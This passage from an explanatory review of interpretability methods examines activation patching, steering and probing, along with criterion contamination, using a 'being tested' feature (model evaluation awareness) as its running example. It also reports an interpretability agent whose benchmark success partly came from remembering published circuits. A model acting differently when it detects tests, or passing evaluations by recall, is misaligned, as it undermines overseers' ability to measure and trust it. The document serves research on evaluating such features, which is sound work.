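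A test prompt then has the activation (1, 0) and an ordinary prompt has (−1, 0). Let *v* be (0.71, 0.71), which points diagonally between the two axes. The patch works as follows:

1. The projection onto *v* is 0.71 for the test and −0.71 for the ordinary prompt, a difference of 1.41.
2. Multiplying *v* by 1.41 gives (1, 1).
3. Adding this to the ordinary prompt's activation gives (0, 1).
4. The second number is now 1, so the model remarks on being tested.

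| What researchers copy from the test | Activation after the patch | Does the model remark on a test? |
|---|---|---|
| The part along (1, 0) | (1, 0) | No |
| The part along (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | No |
| The part along (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | Yes |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | No |

Makelov and colleagues would call the first number "disconnected", because it differs between the prompts but has no influence, and the second "dormant", because it could influence the output but never varies. Patching along the diagonal direction, which combines the two, turns a difference in the first number into a change in the second. The direction would also pass a probing test, because projecting onto it separates tests from ordinary prompts perfectly. A researcher could therefore have a perfect probe and a successful patch for a direction that the model doesn't use.

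Ablation has the same problem, since removing the diagonal direction from the test's activation gives (0.5, −0.5), which also changes the number that later layers read. Ordinary steering can mislead even more easily, because adding (0, 1) to the activation on any prompt produces the remark. By contrast, steering with the average test activation minus the average ordinary activation, which is (2, 0), does nothing. The risk is therefore greatest when researchers train or choose a direction for its effect on the output.

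Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The model read sentences about two people, such as Mary and John, that broke off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right completion was "Mary". Earlier work had traced how the model uses the positions of the two names and found little contribution from the MLP, a block of neurons, in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction inside that MLP and another in the residual stream, the main channel that carries information between layers, so that patching would make the model act as if the names had swapped places. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. At 100% the preference is gone, and above that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

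| What they patched | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP results match the two-number example. Patching one direction had a sizeable effect, but most of it depended on a part of the direction that later weights map to zero, and patching all the MLP activations had the opposite effect. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

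### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed the method for training these directions, disagree with that description in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They say that the patches reveal facts about the network's geometry. Activations naturally vary in ways that later weights ignore, so even a faithful direction may have a large disconnected part.

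Wu and colleagues support this with a toy network from the original paper. The network turns an input *x* into three hidden numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second number plus the third. Makelov and colleagues regard the third number's direction as faithful. Wu and colleagues calculate that removing the disconnected part of this direction leaves only 20% of the patch's effect, so a direction that both sides accept would fail the check.

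However, the 20% depends on how one scales the patch. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1. If the remaining part is rescaled to that length, it keeps the whole effect, but so does the remaining part of the illusory direction. The check can't distinguish the two here because a network with a single output reads only one direction. It may still work in GPT-2, where the later weights read up to 768 of the MLP's 3,072 dimensions.

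Wu and colleagues' complaint about the size of the effect is more persuasive. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They note that lowering the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as a reduction of about 50% without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share such a signal, and that three effects of this size together would change the answer. They also report illusions when patching facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Wu and colleagues object that each of those directions was trained on a single pair of facts, so it may only produce the other answer.

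The disagreement is partly about what counts as the network's real computation. Makelov and colleagues accept that choosing different axes for the hidden numbers in the toy network would make the illusory direction look faithful. They argue that the equivalent change in GPT-2 would have to mix separate components of the model. The alternative is that the MLP contains two representations of name position that normally cancel out, and they find it implausible that many layers would contain such pairs.

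Neither side would accept this MLP direction as GPT-2's representation of name position. Wu and colleagues' own patches changed the answer as intended in about 70% of cases in the residual stream, compared with 4% in the MLP. Both sets of results also support patching the whole activation as a simple check. If that does nothing but patching one direction changes the answer, the direction probably isn't how the model normally carries the information.

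### Why activity doesn't predict the effect of an edit

The dormant pathway is an extreme case of a general problem. Researchers often choose features for edits by how the features' activity varies across natural prompts. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that such observations generally can't determine what an edit will do.

The two prompts from the earlier example, with activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), show why. Suppose the output is 1 for the test prompt and −1 for the ordinary prompt. The model might output the first number in the activation, or the first number plus 100 times the second. Both rules fit the observations perfectly, so any correlation or probe score would be the same under either. But adding (0, 1) to the activation changes the output by 0 under the first rule and raises it by 100 under the second. If the multiplier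 were −100, the output would fall by 100 instead.

The same ambiguity arises whenever the average edit moves the activation in a way that no combination of the observed differences between prompts can reproduce. Guo and colleagues compared groups of at most 11 prompts, whose differences can span at most 10 dimensions. Typically, almost all of the steering edit lay outside that span. More varied prompts would cover more dimensions, but researchers with access to the model's weights can do better by computing the gradient, ∇*F*, which gives the slope of the output *F* with respect to each number in the activation. This takes one backward pass per prompt.

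Guo and colleagues call the resulting forecast an attribution. If Δ is the edit for a given prompt, then

*A* = average of Δᵀ∇*F*

A probe gives a different forecast, *P*. Researchers fit a straight line relating the output to the feature's score across prompts, then read off the change that the edit should produce. The difference between the forecasts has three parts:

*P* − *A* = *q*ᵀ(*s* − *g*) + (*q* − *u*)ᵀ*g* − average of (Δ − *u*)ᵀ(∇*F* − *g*)

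The vector *u* is the average edit, *g* is the average gradient, and *s* holds the slopes of the best straight-line fit of the output to the whole activation. The vector *q* is the change in the whole activation that normally accompanies the change in the probe's score.

- *q*ᵀ(*s* − *g*), the Stein residual, arises when the output curves. The slope of a line drawn between prompts then differs from the slope at each prompt.
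- (*q* − *u*)ᵀ*g*, the omitted-variable term, arises when other parts of the activation usually change along with the feature. If benchmark layout normally accompanies a "being tested" feature, the probe credits the feature with the effects of layout, but an edit changes only the feature.
- The average at the end is the edit–gradient covariance. It matters when the output responds more strongly, or more weakly, on the prompts that get the largest edits. Ablation makes a larger edit where the feature is more active, and the model may be unusually sensitive on those prompts. This term is zero for steering, which makes the same edit everywhere.

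Guo and colleagues give a tiny example of each. The table adds the change that the full edit would actually cause.

| Equally likely activations | Output | Edit | Probe's forecast | Attribution | Actual average change | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1 | *x*³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Stein residual |
| Two numbers that are always equal | The second number | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | 0 | Omitted variable |
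| 0 or 2 | *x*²/4 | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | Edit–gradient covariance |

In the last example, the probe gives the right result for the complete edit and the attribution gives the wrong one. A gradient describes the effect of small changes, so researchers still have to make the edit they care about to see what it does.

### From "Turkish" to four models

Ablating a higher-ranked latent can have a smaller effect than ablating a lower-ranked one, as Guo and colleagues show with Gemma-2-9B and the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The unedited model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method for ranking features by importance had selected 39 latents for this kind of question. Zero-ablating the top-ranked latent raised the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the edit to the top-ranked latent was four times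 as large. The changes in standardised log-probability predicted from gradients were 0.012 for the top-ranked latent and 0.224 for the 23rd, close to the actual changes of 0.015 and 0.201.

They chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required gradient-based selection to have done better. It therefore illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent also slightly raised the probability of the right answer for Lebanon and Italy, but that doesn't establish what the latent represents.

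The main experiments covered GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks such as recalling capitals and simple arithmetic. When ablating a single latent had any effect, gradients correctly predicted the sign of that effect in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, while probes did so in only 17% to 35%.

The probes predicted the correct sign less often than a coin flip would, but many of their failures were predictions of no change. Each probe used only the last token, while ablation also changed earlier tokens. If the latent was inactive at the last token, the probe predicted no change, and Guo and colleagues counted that as a wrong sign. Their comparison therefore exaggerates how often probes predict the wrong sign. Probes that averaged over all tokens nearly always predicted a change, but they were still unreliable, as the predicted sign disagreed with the attribution's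 in 16% to 54% of cases.

Attribution also helped to choose latents. Guo and colleagues used it to select sets of up to ten latents, then ablated them on new prompts. In all 28 combinations of model and task, these sets had larger average effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank test or probe weight. In 23 of the 28, they also had larger average effects than sets chosen by the importance ranking, though that advantage might not hold on other tasks. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly finds that picking the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer.

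### Responding to a concept and promoting it

A feature's activity and its effect can differ because some features mainly respond to a concept in the input and others mainly promote it in the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measure these two roles separately. For each feature, they multiply its direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into predictions. This "logit lens" gives the 20 tokens the feature would promote most if no later layers came between it and the output.

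The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they greatly amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the listed token that the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank *r* and probability *p* in a vocabulary of *V* tokens, they calculate

(1 − *r*/*V*) × *p*

and subtract the same quantity without the edit.

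In two Gemma 2 models, latents in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores but near-zero output scores. Latents in the last third tended to show the reverse, and those in between tended to score low on both. Few individual latents scored high on both.

One latent in layer 8 was active on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Steering with it at moderate strength had no visible effect. At high strength, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, steering with it made the model continue "She saw" with text about a girl whose hair was a mess.

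Both latents could get a one-word label, but "primary" would describe what activates one latent, while "hair" would describe what the other makes the model write. A "being tested" label is ambiguous in the same way. One latent might be active on tests without influencing the reply, while another might make the model talk about tests without ever being active on one. If researchers support the label with activity from the first latent and steering from the second, they haven't shown that either represents recognition of a test. To show that, they would need the same latent to respond to clues that the model is being tested and to affect what the model does with those clues.

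Token-based scores can miss a feature that affects a model's behaviour. For example, a feature that represents being tested might make the model behave more carefully without making it more likely to write the word "test". That feature would have a low output score, and it might well be one of the middle-layer latents that score low on both measures.

Arad and colleagues report that discarding latents with low output scores makes steering two to three times as effective on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. But some of that gain appeared before they discarded anything. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the original AxBench score for autoencoders was 0.191. Arad and colleagues got 0.293 with no filter and 0.546 with the strictest one. In a later layer, the three scores were 0.140, 0.387 and 0.470. The filter therefore improved their own results by a factor of about 1.9 in the earlier layer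 and 1.2 in the later one. It also dropped the concepts whose latents had low output scores, so the comparison with methods scored on every concept is too favourable to autoencoders.

### Controls and what they rule out

Suppose 1% of replies mention a test, and steering with the "being tested" feature raises that share to 30%. Each control below tests a different explanation for the increase.

| Control | Explanation it tests | Result that favours the label |
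|---|---|---|
| Pass the activation through the autoencoder without changing any latent | Reconstruction error causes the remarks | Still about 1% |
| Add random directions of the same length | Any disturbance of this size causes them | Still about 1% |
| Steer with neighbouring concepts, such as school exams, suspicion and benchmark layout | The feature represents something broader or merely related | Different changes in behaviour |
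| Vary the strength within the range found on natural prompts | The effect needs activations that the model never produces | Remarks increase with strength inside that range |
| Measure unrelated abilities and the quality of the writing | The edit damages the model generally | Little change |

Random directions are a weak control. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction barely overlaps with any particular direction that later layers use, so almost any meaningful feature will do better. It is fairer to compare the feature with other latents from the same autoencoder, or with directions made by scrambling the procedure that produced it, as Noël did for probes.

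Comparisons with neighbouring concepts matter more for the label. If steering with a "school exams" feature also raises the share of remarks to 30%, the increase isn't evidence for "being tested" over "exams". Researchers would need to measure something the two concepts should affect differently, such as how strictly the model follows safety rules. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* finds that latents close to a probe's direction tend to steer about equally well, so success with one of them doesn't show that it is the model's own unit for the concept.

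The range of steering strengths needs care because a large edit can push the model into states that it never reaches on its own. Guo and colleagues found that attribution matched the actual effect of steering almost exactly for small steps. When they scaled the step to the latent's highest observed activation, attribution still had the right sign for nearly every latent. At five times that level, the estimate was wrong by more than half its own size for most latents. The most influential latents also changed with step size. Attribution identified the most influential latent in all 28 cases with small steps, but in only 5 with the largest steps, where random choice would have been right in about 3.

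Arad and colleagues compute their output score by adding ten times the activation of the most active latent on the prompt, and their edit discards the reconstruction error. The score therefore shows what a latent can do when steered very strongly. This is useful for steering but is weaker evidence of the latent's normal role.

To measure side effects, AxBench scores whether the steered text contains the concept, is fluent, and follows the user's instructions. It combines the three scores with a harmonic mean, so one low score sharply reduces the result. Scores of 1, 1 and 0.1 give 0.25, while their ordinary average is 0.7. Language models assign the scores, which introduces other problems.

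Even if a feature passes every control, steering may work by activating a dormant pathway, one the model doesn't normally use. The controls show only that the effect is specific to this direction. Ablating the feature at its natural strength and patching the whole activation help to test whether the model normally uses the direction.

### When steering fails

A feature's label can be right even if steering or ablating the feature has no effect. For example, a model may store the same information in two places and use whichever signal is stronger. If both copies have a value of 1, the model still uses a value of 1 after researchers set one copy to zero. Backup components that take over after an edit can also hide a feature's role.

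Researchers may also edit the wrong place. If the model has already used its recognition of a test by layer 15, a probe may still detect that recognition at layer 20, but changing it there has no effect. An edit can also have no effect if it changes a token that later steps don't use.

The choice of steering strength can also hide an effect. When Arad and colleagues steered with a "hair" latent, weak steering did nothing, moderate steering produced sensible sentences about hair, and strong steering produced only the word "hair" repeated. Testing only the weakest setting would have led to a report of failure, and testing only the strongest could have led researchers to mistake a working feature for general damage.

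When steering with a "being tested" direction has no effect, patching the whole activation can help locate the problem. Researchers copy the activation at that layer and token from a test into a matching ordinary prompt. If the model then starts to behave as it does in tests, the activation there carries something that affects this behavior, and the direction is a likely cause of the failure. If the whole patch also has no effect, they should try another layer or token before concluding that the label is wrong.

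A latent can also be compared with a supervised direction at the same place in the model. If the direction works and the latent fails, the place is not the cause of the failure. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built supervised directions for the task with Mary and John. They took the average activation for all prompts with a given name in a given role and subtracted the overall average. They then judged edits made with autoencoders against these directions, and some autoencoders trained on the task's own sentences did about as well.

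How much a steering failure counts against the label depends on which of these explanations researchers have ruled out. Suppose steering would fail 90% of the time if the label were wrong, and 40% of the time if it were right, because of backups or a badly chosen layer or strength. A failure then turns even odds into 9 to 4 against the label. If the researchers have tried several layers and strengths, and have shown that a whole-activation patch works, steering might fail only 10% of the time with a correct label, and a failure would make the odds 9 to 1 against. Either way, a developer who planned to use that edit to suppress recognition of tests should not rely on it.

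## Checking whether the test was contaminated

To score a steering experiment, someone has to decide whether each reply shows the concept, and scoring a probe requires a list of which prompts were tests. These decisions and lists are the criteria we compare a feature against. A feature can match a criterion closely because it measures the right construct, or because something irrelevant to the construct affected both the feature and the criterion.

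Industrial psychologists, who check hiring tests against ratings of people's work, have studied this problem since the 1940s. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, gives the classic example. A supervisor learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test, then rates the employee's decisions at work. Knowing the score may affect the rating as much as the employee's ability does. The ratings will then agree with the test even if the test has nothing to do with the job.

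SIOP calls this criterion contamination, which means introducing extraneous elements into the criterion. Leaving out relevant elements is called criterion deficiency. Both terms come from Brogden and Taylor's 1950 paper *The theory and classification of criterion bias*. By then psychologists had run hundreds of validity studies, but according to the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991), they had taken much more care over their tests than over the criteria.

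A criterion can be both contaminated and deficient. Suppose researchers judge a "being tested" feature by whether steered replies mention a test. The criterion is contaminated if a stray remark about school exams counts as a success. It is deficient because a model that recognises a test may follow rules more strictly without mentioning the test.

### How much a shared factor adds

Suppose an irrelevant factor, *S*, makes up 40% of the variance of both a feature's score, *X*, and the criterion, *Y*, and they have nothing else in common. If every quantity has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then

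*X* = √0.4 *S* + √0.6 *E*₁

*Y* = √0.4 *S* + √0.6 *E*₂

where *E*₁ and *E*₂ are unrelated to *S* and to each other. The correlation is the average of *X* × *Y*, and every product except the one with *S* in both parts averages to zero:

*r* = √0.4 × √0.4 = 0.40

The feature therefore correlates 0.40 with the criterion without measuring the construct at all, and researchers in many fields would publish a correlation of that size.

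Now suppose the construct also makes up 20% of the variance of each, and is unrelated to *S*. The two contributions add up:

*r* = √(0.2 × 0.2) + √(0.4 × 0.4) = 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60

Two-thirds of this correlation comes from the irrelevant factor. If researchers removed *S* from the criterion, the criterion's variance would fall to 0.6 and the correlation to 0.2/√0.6, or about 0.26.

| Construct's share of each | Where the irrelevant factor makes up 40% | Correlation |
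|---|---|---|
| None | Both | 0.40 |
| 20% | Both | 0.60 |
| 20% | Both, but it raises one and lowers the other | −0.20 |
| 20% | The criterion only | 0.20 |
| 20% | The feature's score only, after researchers clean the criterion | 0.26 |

An irrelevant factor inflates the score when it pushes the feature and the criterion in the same direction. *Evaluating Criterion*, a textbook chapter from Texas Wesleyan University, also counts random measurement error as contamination. Random error only weakens a correlation, so this kind of contamination can hide a real relation.

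### Confounds need a different remedy

Contamination is a fault in how someone produced the criterion, unlike a confound, which is a fault in the examples. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a confound in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They built steering directions for ten concepts, first from examples on a natural mix of topics and then from examples that were about 90% on one topic. With the skewed examples, a direction based on simple averages pointed mostly towards the topic (a cosine similarity of 0.849), and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Subtracting the topic's direction raised the score to 0.583.

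The method of grading stayed the same throughout, so the fault lay in the directions. Researchers can fix a confound like this, or like the benchmark format that affected Devbunova's probes, by collecting examples in which the concept and the confound vary separately. A judge that gives credit for the word "test" has to be replaced or given different instructions, because it will give the same credit on new examples. To tell the two faults apart, researchers can have someone who knows nothing about the feature regrade the same outputs. If the score changes a lot, the original grading is suspect.

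### Choosing and testing on the same examples

The Mechanistic Validity website says the most common reliability failure in current practice is overlap between the prompts used for discovery and those used for evaluation. It recommends setting some prompts aside for evaluation before the search begins.

Overlap can also enter later, when researchers set the steering strength. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) covers 512 concepts, with five questions for each. GPT-4o marked each of the steered models' answers 0 or 1, and each question's score was its highest mark at any strength.

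Suppose a judge wrongly gives 10% of answers a score of 1. At a single strength, a useless direction scores 0.10. With ten strengths and independent mistakes, the chance that at least one answer scores 1 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, so the same direction scores 0.65. Real mistakes probably aren't independent, which would make the inflation smaller. Researchers could measure it by giving a random direction the same ten attempts.

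*How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) also reports each direction's best score over a range of strengths. *AxBench* (2025), the source of the steering benchmark, avoids the problem by choosing the strength on half of the instructions and scoring on the other half.

### One model as author and examiner

AxBench has a different weakness. Its concepts are automatically generated labels for SAE latents. GPT-4o-mini wrote the text used to test whether a feature detects each concept, and it also graded the steered replies. *MetaSteer* (2026) notes that steering research often uses a single model to both generate and evaluate the outputs.

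If that model takes "being tested" to mean sitting a school exam, it will write passages about exams. Steering with a direction built from those passages will make replies mention exams, and the same model will mark those replies as correct. All the results agree, but none of them concerns an AI system recognising a safety test.

Text written from a label also tends to contain the label's vocabulary. On AxBench, a classifier that only counted words detected concepts with an average AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.695 for the latents that had supplied the labels. Choosing latents using labelled examples raised the latents' average to 0.917 but did not improve steering. This selection may have mostly favoured latents that respond to wording, but the lack of improvement could also be because latents that respond to a concept often aren't the ones that promote it.

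Using a second model as the judge helps only partly. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) uses the same human-written description of each concept to seed the prompts for building the steering direction and to tell the judge what to grade. The paper repeats the grading with two other models, which guards against one judge's quirks but not against a poor description. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write the sentences for finding concepts and a Qwen model grade the steered text, but models trained on similar text may still misread a label in the same way.

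### Judges that reward the name

A judge has to know which concept to look for, but the concept's name also suggests which words to count. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) uses AxBench-style instructions that name the concept, tell the judge to "point out references to the concept", and request a rating from 0 to 2 that ignores grammar, coherence and fluency. Under such instructions, a reply that breaks off to announce "This is a test" would probably score higher than one that becomes more cautious without mentioning a test. A separate fluency score penalises gibberish, but not a fluent sentence that mentions a test for no reason. The AxBench researchers acknowledge that models can "cheat" with fragments.

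Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, found that their judge accepted text as showing "evil" when it only contained related words such as "cold" and "sad", so they rewrote the judge's instructions. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) studies scoring bias more generally, where a judge systematically gives different scores to answers that differ only in details that don't affect their meaning. One of its tests adds an academic-style citation to an answer.

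Two judges can give similar average scores because they share a bias, such as rewarding the concept's vocabulary. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that its main steering method improved results by 15.25% according to a DeepSeek judge and 15.42% according to GPT-4o. On 7,200 individual comparisons, however, the judges agreed only 59.2% of the time (kappa 0.39), and rewording the instructions changed individual judgements about as much as changing the judge. The similar averages still make it less likely that one judge's quirks produced the result.

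Hiding which replies are steered removes one source of bias. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), the judge receives a steered reply, an unsteered reply and a reply steered with a random direction of the same size, in shuffled order. The random direction serves as a control, but it can have effects of its own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two steering strengths. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) found that random directions did about as well as trained ones on several tasks when the steering strength adapted to the context, so a good score in those cases is weak evidence about the direction.

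Appapogu and colleagues address a case of criterion deficiency, in which a direction for "animals" can get full marks for the concept while producing only dogs. They often saw this kind of collapse when they steered by adding a single direction, so they added a score for the diversity of the output. In their smallest model, prompting for the concept beat an average-difference direction by 0.61 to 0.41 on the older combined score. With diversity included, prompting was slightly behind, at 0.98 to 1.04, although that gap is small compared with the variation between data splits. A "being tested" direction that only made a model mention multiple-choice exams would likewise get full marks from a judge that looks for any mention of a test.

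### Agents that may remember the answer

Researchers have begun to use AI agents to run interpretability experiments and explain the results. A natural way to grade an agent is to ask it to reproduce a published finding, but the agent's underlying model may have been trained on the paper.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six published circuit analyses to reproduce. A circuit is a set of model components that together perform a task. The agent ran experiments on each component and described its role, and GPT-5 matched the descriptions to the published ones. The agent seemed competitive with human experts.

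Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude about the circuit for the task with Mary and John, without letting it run any experiments. Claude listed individual components by layer and number, along with their published roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the paper, so the agent and the judge might both have drawn on the same source.

This was not obvious from the agent's ordinary work. Claude had not mentioned recognising the task, most of its explanations did not use the paper's terminology, and it still made mistakes. For other circuits, it could often guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone.

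To test how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with shuffled copies. Accuracy changed little until the shuffled share exceeded 70%, then fell sharply. Memory alone can't explain the agent's performance, because an agent that ignored the experiments would have done equally well on fully shuffled results. At lower noise levels, the agent might have been using its memory or finding the real pattern despite the noise.

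The published answers weren't entirely reliable either. One attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, had the published label "previous-token head", but in 150 fresh examples it attended most strongly to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that described the head correctly could have lost marks for not matching the label.

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't use published descriptions. If two attention heads have the same function, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. For the circuit that Claude remembered, the experts' groups scored 0.21, random groups −0.28, and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. The measure tests how an agent groups components, but not whether it names the groups correctly.

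*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) faces the same risk because it includes replication tasks based on ten well-known interpretability results. *ReplicationBench* (2025), an astrophysics benchmark, checked for this by taking away the agents' tools and making them guess every answer. They got under 9% right, which gives a rough idea of how much memory could contribute. To run the same check on a feature, one could ask an agent to label a latent from its index number alone.

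A test is less likely to be contaminated if its answers are unpublished. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses partly artificial circuits whose true workings researchers can recover. These circuits are smaller and tidier than most natural ones, so success on them may not carry over to natural circuits.

### An audit with numbers

An invented example shows how to audit a steering result. Researchers search 16,000 latents for the one that best separates 200 safety-test prompts from 200 ordinary prompts. A language model reads passages that activate this latent and labels it "being tested". The researchers then steer with the latent at eight strengths on 100 everyday requests, and the language model that wrote the label judges whether each reply shows "being tested". At the best strength, 62 of the 100 replies pass, compared with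 4 without steering.

An auditor asks five questions in order:

1. Who chose the examples? The everyday requests played no part in finding the latent, so they can provide a fair test. The original 400 prompts could not.
2. Who wrote the labels? The judge did. The auditor has a person write a definition of "being tested" without seeing any steered replies, and gives it to a judge from another model family. Now 55 replies pass.
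3. What did the judge see? It knew that every reply was steered. When the auditor shuffles steered and unsteered replies together, 50 steered replies pass and 5 unsteered ones do.
4. What did the researchers hold out? Nothing, because they chose the strength on the same requests they scored. The auditor fixes the strength and runs 100 new requests. This time 44 replies pass, still with 5 passing unsteered.
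5. What does a deliberately wrong label score? The auditor asks the judge about the same 44-scoring set of replies under two other labels. Under "gardening", 2 pass. Under "school exams", 37 pass.

The gardening result shows that the judge doesn't accept everything, but the school-exams result is more troubling. Of the 100 replies, 32 passed under both "being tested" and "school exams", 12 passed only under "being tested", and 5 only under "school exams". If the two labels fitted equally well, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 would occur about 14% of the time. Steering has a clear effect, since 39 more replies pass with it than without it, but there is little evidence that "being tested" describes that effect better than "school exams" does. The researchers can say that amplifying this latent makes the model write about tests or exams.

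A wrong label that is unrelated to the feature can therefore test whether the judge is reliable, while one close to the proposed name can test whether that name is accurate. Chen's shuffled descriptions tested the judge. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), human reviewers compared steered and unsteered outputs without knowing which was which. About half the questions named the opposite of the steered concept, so a reviewer who simply favoured the more striking output would get those wrong.

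Some scores can't detect a wrong label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests for this by marking extra, random inputs as examples of a concept, which should lower the concept's score. Suppose a feature matches a concept perfectly and the extra marks double the number of marked inputs. The feature is now active on half of the marked inputs and inactive on the other half. Precision, the share of active inputs that are marked, stays at 1, while F₁, which also accounts for the marked inputs the feature misses, falls from 1 to 0.67. Most of the measures in the paper failed either this test or its counterpart, which removes correct marks.

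The label also needs checking when a feature scores badly, because a low score may reflect a bad label on a useful latent. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAE latents performed nearly as well on AxBench as LoRA, a fine-tuning method, after a supervised procedure had selected and relabelled them.

### If no criterion is fully independent

A strict auditor could reject almost every criterion. Somebody has to define "being tested", and that person has usually seen what the feature does.

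Human raters only partly solve this problem, because people who know the label and read the same text may also give credit for the word "test". *Does Steering Break Your Model?* cites a check of AxBench's judge in which agreement was 0.58 between the judge and people, and 0.57 among the people themselves. The reviewers in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* agreed with an automatic judge at a kappa of 0.62. These figures suggest that the judge can stand in for people, but both could share this error. Xenos and colleagues reduced one kind of influence on raters by revealing information in stages, so that one judgement would not affect the next.

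It also helps to use scorers with different weaknesses. *Genesis Steering* (2026) used a judge from a different model family than the steered models to measure whether they complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. On harmful requests, the judge agreed with a specialised classifier at a kappa of 0.74. On harmless ones, its kappa with a program that searched for explicit refusal phrases was 0.70, though the judge found more refusals (46.3% against 34.4%). For "being tested", a program rather than a language model could record whether the model follows a stated rule more strictly. This would miss other effects of recognising a test, but mentioning a test would not raise the score.

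The second criterion doesn't have to be completely free of the irrelevant factor. In the earlier calculation, the construct made up 20% of both measures, the irrelevant factor made up 40%, and the correlation was 0.60. If the irrelevant factor makes up only 10% of the second criterion, the correlation falls to 0.20 + √(0.4 × 0.1), or 0.40. A drop like this suggests contamination, provided the second criterion captures the construct as well as the first does, since capturing less of it would also lower the correlation.

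How much independence researchers need depends on what they are deciding. A judge that gives every steering method the same undeserved credit can still rank the methods correctly. But its scores aren't enough to justify naming a feature "being tested", because the undeserved credit may account for the entire score.

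## Comparing several concepts across several methods

To estimate how much a method inflates a label's score, researchers can use the same method to score other concepts. If a judge finds "being tested" in steered replies and finds "school exams" in them almost as often, much of the score doesn't depend on the label. Campbell and Fiske turned this idea into a general design, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, in which researchers measure several constructs, each by several methods, and compare all the correlations.

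Campbell and Fiske treat every measure as a combination of a trait and a method. Method variance is the variation in scores that comes from the method. They cite a 1920 finding that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63. The two qualities are unlikely to be so closely related, so the raters were probably letting a general impression of each teacher affect both ratings.

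### How to read the matrix

Each row and each column of the matrix stands for one construct measured by one method. The cells are of four kinds:

- Reliabilities, on the main diagonal, compare two attempts to measure the same construct by the same method.
- Convergent correlations compare the same construct across different methods. Campbell and Fiske call a line of these a validity diagonal.
- Same-method correlations compare different constructs measured by one method.
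- The remaining correlations compare measures that share neither construct nor method.

Campbell and Fiske give four criteria:

1. Convergent correlations should be clearly above zero, and large enough to justify further work.
2. Each convergent correlation should be higher than the correlations in its row and column between measures that share neither construct nor method.
3. A measure should correlate more highly with a different method's measure of the same construct than with its own method's measures of other constructs.
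4. The constructs should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever methods researchers use.

Published tests often failed the second criterion, even though it sounds obvious. In a 1936 study, three subtests of "social intelligence" correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with one another, but between 0.29 and 0.40 with subtests of general mental alertness that used a different kind of task. Campbell and Fiske conclude that the data gave no support for social intelligence as a separate trait.

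The third criterion is harder to meet. When a researcher measured rats' hunger and thirst with an activity wheel, the two measures correlated at 0.87. The hunger measure correlated with itself at only 0.83 on a retest, so the scores probably depended heavily on how rats behave in a wheel.

### An invented matrix for "being tested"

Suppose researchers have three features, labelled "being tested", "benchmark format" and "formal tone". The "being tested" feature separates tests from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.97 on the usual held-out prompts. The researchers now collect 400 prompts in which tests, layout and tone vary separately, and measure each construct on every prompt in three ways:

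- The probe score is the projection of the activation onto the feature's direction.
- The rating comes from a person who sees only the prompt and the label, and judges how well they fit.
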